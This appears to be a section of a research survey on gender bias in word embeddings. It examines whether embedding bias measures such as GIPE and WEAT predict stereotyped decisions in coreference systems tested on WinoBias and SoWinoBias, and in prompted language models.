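GIPE measures bias in an embedding, but an embedding affects people only through the software that uses it. Researchers have mostly looked for such effects in coreference resolution, which means deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. A neural coreference system uses word vectors as part of its input to score each earlier noun as a match for the pronoun, then links the pronoun to the noun with the highest score. If it links "she" to "nurse" more readily than to "doctor", it will misread some texts about female doctors.

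### Gendered pronouns in WinoBias

The standard test is WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each of its 3,160 sentences mentions two people by occupation and refers to one of them with a gendered pronoun, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Labour statistics determine which gender is stereotypical for each occupation. Most physicians in the United States are men, so this sentence is pro-stereotypical. Changing "he" to "she" makes it anti-stereotypical, but the pronoun still refers to the physician.

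In sentences like this one, called Type 1, a system needs some knowledge of the situation to tell who the pronoun refers to. In Type 2 sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", grammar alone is enough. A system passes if, for each type, it is equally accurate on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences.

None of the three systems in the 2018 study passed. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 21.1 points higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. The neural system scored 76.0 on pro-stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones.

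The researchers tried two remedies, hard-debiased word vectors and data augmentation. To augment the data, they copied the training documents, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she" in the copies, and trained the system on both versions. This balances a corpus in which over 80% of the people mentioned with a gendered pronoun are male. With names replaced by placeholders, the neural system's Type 1 gap was 21.3 points. Debiased vectors reduced it to 7.9, augmentation to 5.9, and both together to 1.1.

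WinoBias sentences are designed to be hard, so these gaps overstate the effect on ordinary text. Swapping the genders in a standard set of documents lowered the neural system's F1 only from 66.4 to 65.9, because other clues usually make clear what a pronoun refers to.

### Neutral words in SoWinoBias

WinoBias tests direct bias, since every sentence links an occupation to "he" or "she". In *Second Order WinoBias*, Dawkins introduces SoWinoBias, a test with no gendered words. A typical sentence is "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." Each sentence pairs a stereotypically male occupation with a stereotypically female one and uses an adjective that writers tend to use for women. "They" always refers to the second occupation. The example is pro-stereotypical because that occupation is "nurse", and swapping "doctor" and "nurse" makes it anti-stereotypical. When the adjective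 is unflattering, such as "fussy", the verb is "disliked".

The vocabulary consists of 16 occupations for each gender, 16 positive adjectives and 16 negative ones. Dawkins reports 4,096 sentences on each side. All combinations would give 8,192, so either the test uses half of them or Dawkins counts positive and negative adjectives separately.

Some of the words are poor examples of a stereotype. "Editor" is on the female list and "salesperson" is on the male list, although women are 52% of editors and 48% of salespeople in the statistics WinoBias uses. The adjectives come from a statistical model of how writers describe women and men, and they include "infected" and "damned".

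The pronoun "they" is also ambiguous. The scoring assumes that it refers to exactly one of the two occupations, but it could refer to the doctor and the nurse together, and Dawkins notes that some people use the singular "they" only for someone who is non-binary.

Coreference systems of the time handled singular "they" poorly. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) reports that a public demonstration of one system could not handle it. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) cites an experiment on texts about non-binary people, in which 35% of the pronouns were singular "they". The best system had an F1 of 34.3% on these texts, compared with 60% on a standard test. This weakness should reduce accuracy on both sides of SoWinoBias, but it need not create a gap between them.

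### What the gap measures

If the system has to choose one of the two occupations, its accuracy scores determine how often it picks each kind. Let p be its accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences and a its accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones. It picks the female-stereotyped occupation in a share p of the pro-stereotypical sentences and 1 − a of the anti-stereotypical ones, or (1 + p − a)/2 overall. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the gap p − a is 17.4 points, so the system picks the female-stereotyped occupation 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased system.

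The average of p and a is the share of sentences in which the system picks the second occupation. It is 55.5% for GloVe, not much better than guessing. A system that always picked the second occupation would get a perfect score without using the adjective.

A more serious problem is that all the adjectives are stereotypically female. The gap could arise because "beautiful" makes the system favour "nurse", or because the system tends to link "they" to words like "nurse" whatever the adjective. Adding stereotypically male adjectives would distinguish the two explanations, because the preference should reverse only if the first is correct.

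### Results with and without augmentation

Dawkins used a coreference system from 2018 that takes static vectors and ELMo's contextual vectors as input. She replaced the static vectors with debiased ones, left ELMo unchanged, and trained the system with and without gender-swapped data. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A negative gap means the system did better on anti-stereotypical sentences.

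| Embedding | WinoBias | WinoBias, augmented | SoWinoBias | SoWinoBias, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard-debiased | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe, gender coordinate dropped | 2.3 | −7.0 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN-Debias | 19.6 | −3.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Without augmentation, GN-GloVe almost closes the WinoBias gap but has no benefit on SoWinoBias. This fits how it changed the neighbours of "nurse", moving "woman" far away but leaving "housekeeper" in place. RAN-Debias, which pushes words away from neighbours with a high beta, is the least effective method on WinoBias but the most effective on SoWinoBias, where it reduces the gap by 41%. INLP, which removes many directions that predict gender, has the widest SoWinoBias gap of all.

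Augmentation completely changes the ranking of the embeddings. The gap falls from 17.4 to 6.4 for ordinary GloVe and even further, to 2.4, for GN-GloVe, but hardly changes for RAN-Debias. Swapping "he" and "she" leaves sentences with "they" unchanged, so the gap may shrink because the system learns to rely less on the gendered part of any word's vector.

Augmentation nearly doubles the gap for hard-debiased vectors, to 27.0 points, because accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences rises from 63.6% to 77.1% while accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones stays at about 50%. Dawkins doesn't explain this result, and it isn't obvious why augmentation would have opposite effects on hard-debiased vectors and GN-GloVe.

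The result could be due to chance. The study gives a single result for each combination of vectors and training data, and doesn't indicate how much it would vary if the system were retrained. The large number of test sentences doesn't reveal this variation, because all of them test the same trained system. Without augmentation, RAN-Debias has the smallest gap and INLP the largest for both positive and negative adjectives, so the ranking at least does not depend on one half of the adjectives.

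### Which embedding measure tracks the gap

Besides measuring GIPE and recoverability, Dawkins compared the adjectives' average similarity to the female-stereotyped occupations with their average similarity to the male-stereotyped ones, using a version of WEAT. This WEAT score comes closest to the association that SoWinoBias tests. It was 0.064 for GloVe, 0.047 for hard-debiased vectors, 0.066 for GN-GloVe, 0.040 for RAN-Debias and 0.017 for INLP.

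Dawkins gives no correlations, but ranking the five embeddings on each measure and on the SoWinoBias gap yields these values:

| Embedding measure | Rank correlation with gap | Rank correlation with gap, augmented |
|---|---|---|
| GIPE, all neutral words | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| GIPE, 64 stereotyped words | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| WEAT, adjectives with occupations | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Recoverability, by clustering or classifier | −0.2 | −0.6 |

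GIPE is the best predictor without augmentation, but five embeddings are too few to establish this. A random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

INLP accounts for most of the disagreement between the measures. GIPE and WEAT both rank the other four embeddings in order of their gaps. INLP has the lowest WEAT score and hides gender best from classifiers, yet it has the widest gap. Making gender hard to recover from the vectors was therefore not enough to make the system's decisions less stereotyped.

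When the training data are augmented, embeddings with lower GIPE tend to have wider gaps. No measure of the embeddings could have predicted the gaps both with and without augmentation, because an embedding gets the same score in both cases, while the two sets of gaps have a rank correlation of −0.6. How a developer trains the system can matter more than any property of the vectors.

WinoBias has a clearer relationship with the embeddings. Dawkins also measured how much closer the adjectives are to words like "she" than to words like "he". Across the five embeddings, the size of that association has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the unaugmented WinoBias gap, with only GN-GloVe and the hard-debiased vectors out of order. This fits the idea that a measure works best when it concerns the same kind of association as the task, but it is one of several correlations that could be computed from the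 same embeddings.

### The same vectors in two systems

RAN-Debias had looked far better on WinoBias a year earlier. In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar and colleagues tested it on Type 1 sentences in a 2017 system that used only static vectors. The gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical scores was 0.4 points, compared with 30.2 for GloVe and 15.7 for hard-debiased vectors. Compared with GloVe, RAN-Debias lowered the pro-stereotypical score from 76.2 to 61.4 and raised the anti-stereotypical score from 46.0 to 61.8, so the average hardly changed. They suggest that GloVe's high pro-stereotypical score depended on gender cues rather than skill at the task.

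In Dawkins's newer system, the gap was 19.6 points for RAN-Debias but only 2.3 for GN-GloVe, down from 16.1 in the older system. ELMo's unaltered vectors may have supplied the gender information that RAN-Debias had removed, but this cannot fully explain the larger gap, because GN-GloVe was used alongside the same ELMo vectors. Neither study tested why the ranking of the two methods reversed. Results from one system evidently do not reliably predict results in another, even when the task and the static vectors are the same.

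### Does separating words help?

Dawkins concludes that reducing indirect bias in the embedding does not reduce the latent associations between adjectives and occupations or the bias in coreference decisions. Her figures are more favourable than this conclusion. The WEAT association fell by 37% with RAN-Debias and 73% with INLP, but remained statistically significant with both. RAN-Debias also had the smallest SoWinoBias gap without augmentation and the highest average accuracy, at 65.1%. Dawkins acknowledges that reducing GIPE further might narrow the gap further.

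The comparison between RAN-Debias and hard debiasing is the most relevant to beta, because the methods differ mainly in that RAN-Debias separates the pairs that beta flags. The gap was 10.2 points with RAN-Debias and 14.3 with hard debiasing. This is weak evidence that acting on beta changes a system's decisions in the intended direction, because a four-point difference between two single training runs could be noise. Repeating each run ten times would show whether it is.

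The conclusion is stronger as practical advice. Ordinary GloVe with augmentation had a gap of 6.4, smaller than RAN-Debias's gap with or without augmentation. With augmented training data, three of the four debiased embeddings did worse than ordinary GloVe. Changing the static vectors already requires retraining the coreference system, so augmentation adds little work.

### Evidence from other measures and tasks

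The largest early study of whether embedding measures predict bias in applications found that they usually don't. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models for coreference and hate speech detection, in English and Spanish. They made the embeddings more or less biased, then compared changes in WEAT with changes in the application's bias. For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the WinoBias gap when the embeddings were word2vec, but none when they were fastText. For hate speech detection, there was mostly no correlation, and sometimes a negative one.

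Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had been measuring different biases. The earlier study had used WEAT lists about careers, science and the arts, whereas WinoBias concerns particular occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and calculated WEAT from the occupations and pronouns in WinoBias. The rank correlation between WEAT and the WinoBias gap was between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists, and between 0.83 and 0.91 with the WinoBias words.

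Matching the words did not help with hate speech detection, where the correlations for gender ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that the vectors of individual words matter less there because a hateful word does not by itself make a message hate speech. A coreference system has to link one particular word to another, which is close to what WEAT measures.

The high correlations are also partly due to the study's design. To produce embeddings with different amounts of bias, Katô and Miyao altered the associations of the WinoBias words and their neighbours, so changes to the same words affected both the WEAT score and the application's results. A low WEAT score did not guarantee fairness, since an embedding with a score of zero still produced a gap of about 10 points.

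In studies of contextual models, the correlation between internal measures and application bias has also depended on the dataset and the measure. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with application bias when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when they calculated the internal measure from WinoBias sentences instead. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several measures with the bias of five language models in classifying biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with this bias, while other measures correlated much less strongly.

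Apart from Dawkins's experiments, none of these studies includes GIPE, and none tests beta. The evidence about WEAT gives some reason to expect that beta would predict decisions best when computed for the exact words the application has to link. For SoWinoBias, those would be the 1,024 pairs formed by its 32 adjectives and 32 occupations. GIPE instead counts neighbours, and "beautiful" may not be among the 100 nearest neighbours of "nurse".

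### Associations and decisions in language models

For prompted language models, researchers compare the model's underlying preferences with its answers. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave WinoBias sentences to four language models. For each occupation, they compared how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. They did this first using the probabilities of the possible answers, then using the model's replies to a prompt. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher across occupations in every model.

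That correlation is much higher than the usual figures for embeddings, but a high correlation is easier to get here because both measurements concern the same choice in the same sentences, and the comparison is between occupations within a model. It shows that prompting preserves the pattern of bias across occupations, though its size can change. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%.

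An experiment that changes a model's preferences is more informative than a correlation. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. The models' predictions on credit, employment and income datasets then became fairer in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. Because the training targeted explicit associations with women and men, the results support reducing direct bias but do not test the effect of reducing indirect bias.

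A strong association can also have no visible effect on a decision. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to estimate social status from Chilean surnames. Seven gave significantly higher estimates for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored applications, such as for university admission or hiring, that differed only in surname. The differences in scores were close to zero for most models, and the correlation between association and decision across models was only 0.20. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest difference in status estimates, at 62 percentage points, but essentially no difference in its decisions.

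The study concerns class instead of gender, and a correlation across eight models is imprecise. The applications also contained relevant evidence, such as qualifications, which SoWinoBias sentences lack. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which conveyed people's demographic groups through indirect cues, suggests that such evidence matters. All eight open-weight models showed more bias with indirect cues than with explicit labels when the text did not contain the answer, but bias was close to zero when it did. The 2018 coreference study found much the same in ordinary documents, where other clues made gender nearly irrelevant.

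### Gender bias without gender words

Recent experiments confirm that language models respond to gender associations even when a prompt contains no gendered words. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Concepts with a female stereotype raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, even though walking past a shop reveals almost nothing about a person. Averaged over all 124 concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as when the person engaged with the concept, for example by shopping at the store.

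The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight small open models, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The experiment also tests direct bias in the sense used for embeddings, because the model has to link a neutral but stereotyped concept to "male" or "female".

The study also examined links between neutral words. After "Henry likes koalas", models tended to name a favourite food for Michael that was closer in meaning to "koalas" than the food they would otherwise have named. All nine models did this more often than chance. A concept can therefore influence an answer about someone it has nothing to do with, but this example does not involve gender.

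*It's How You Ask* (2026) studied phrasing that research associates with women, such as "Maybe we could draft an email together?" Such phrasing changed the models' replies substantially, while signing the message with a male or female name had only a marginal effect. The experiment comes closer to indirect bias because both the input and the output are neutral. But a tentative request might reasonably receive a different reply from a blunt one, whoever sends it, and the weak effect of names makes it less likely that the models were inferring a gender and acting on it. The link between phrasing and reply may therefore correlate with gender without being caused by it, as with the link between "nurse" and "midwife".

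A version of SoWinoBias for current models would test indirect bias more directly. It could replace the ambiguous pronoun "they" with a question about which person an adjective describes, such as "Who was beautiful?" It could also use both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped adjectives and vary the order of the occupations.
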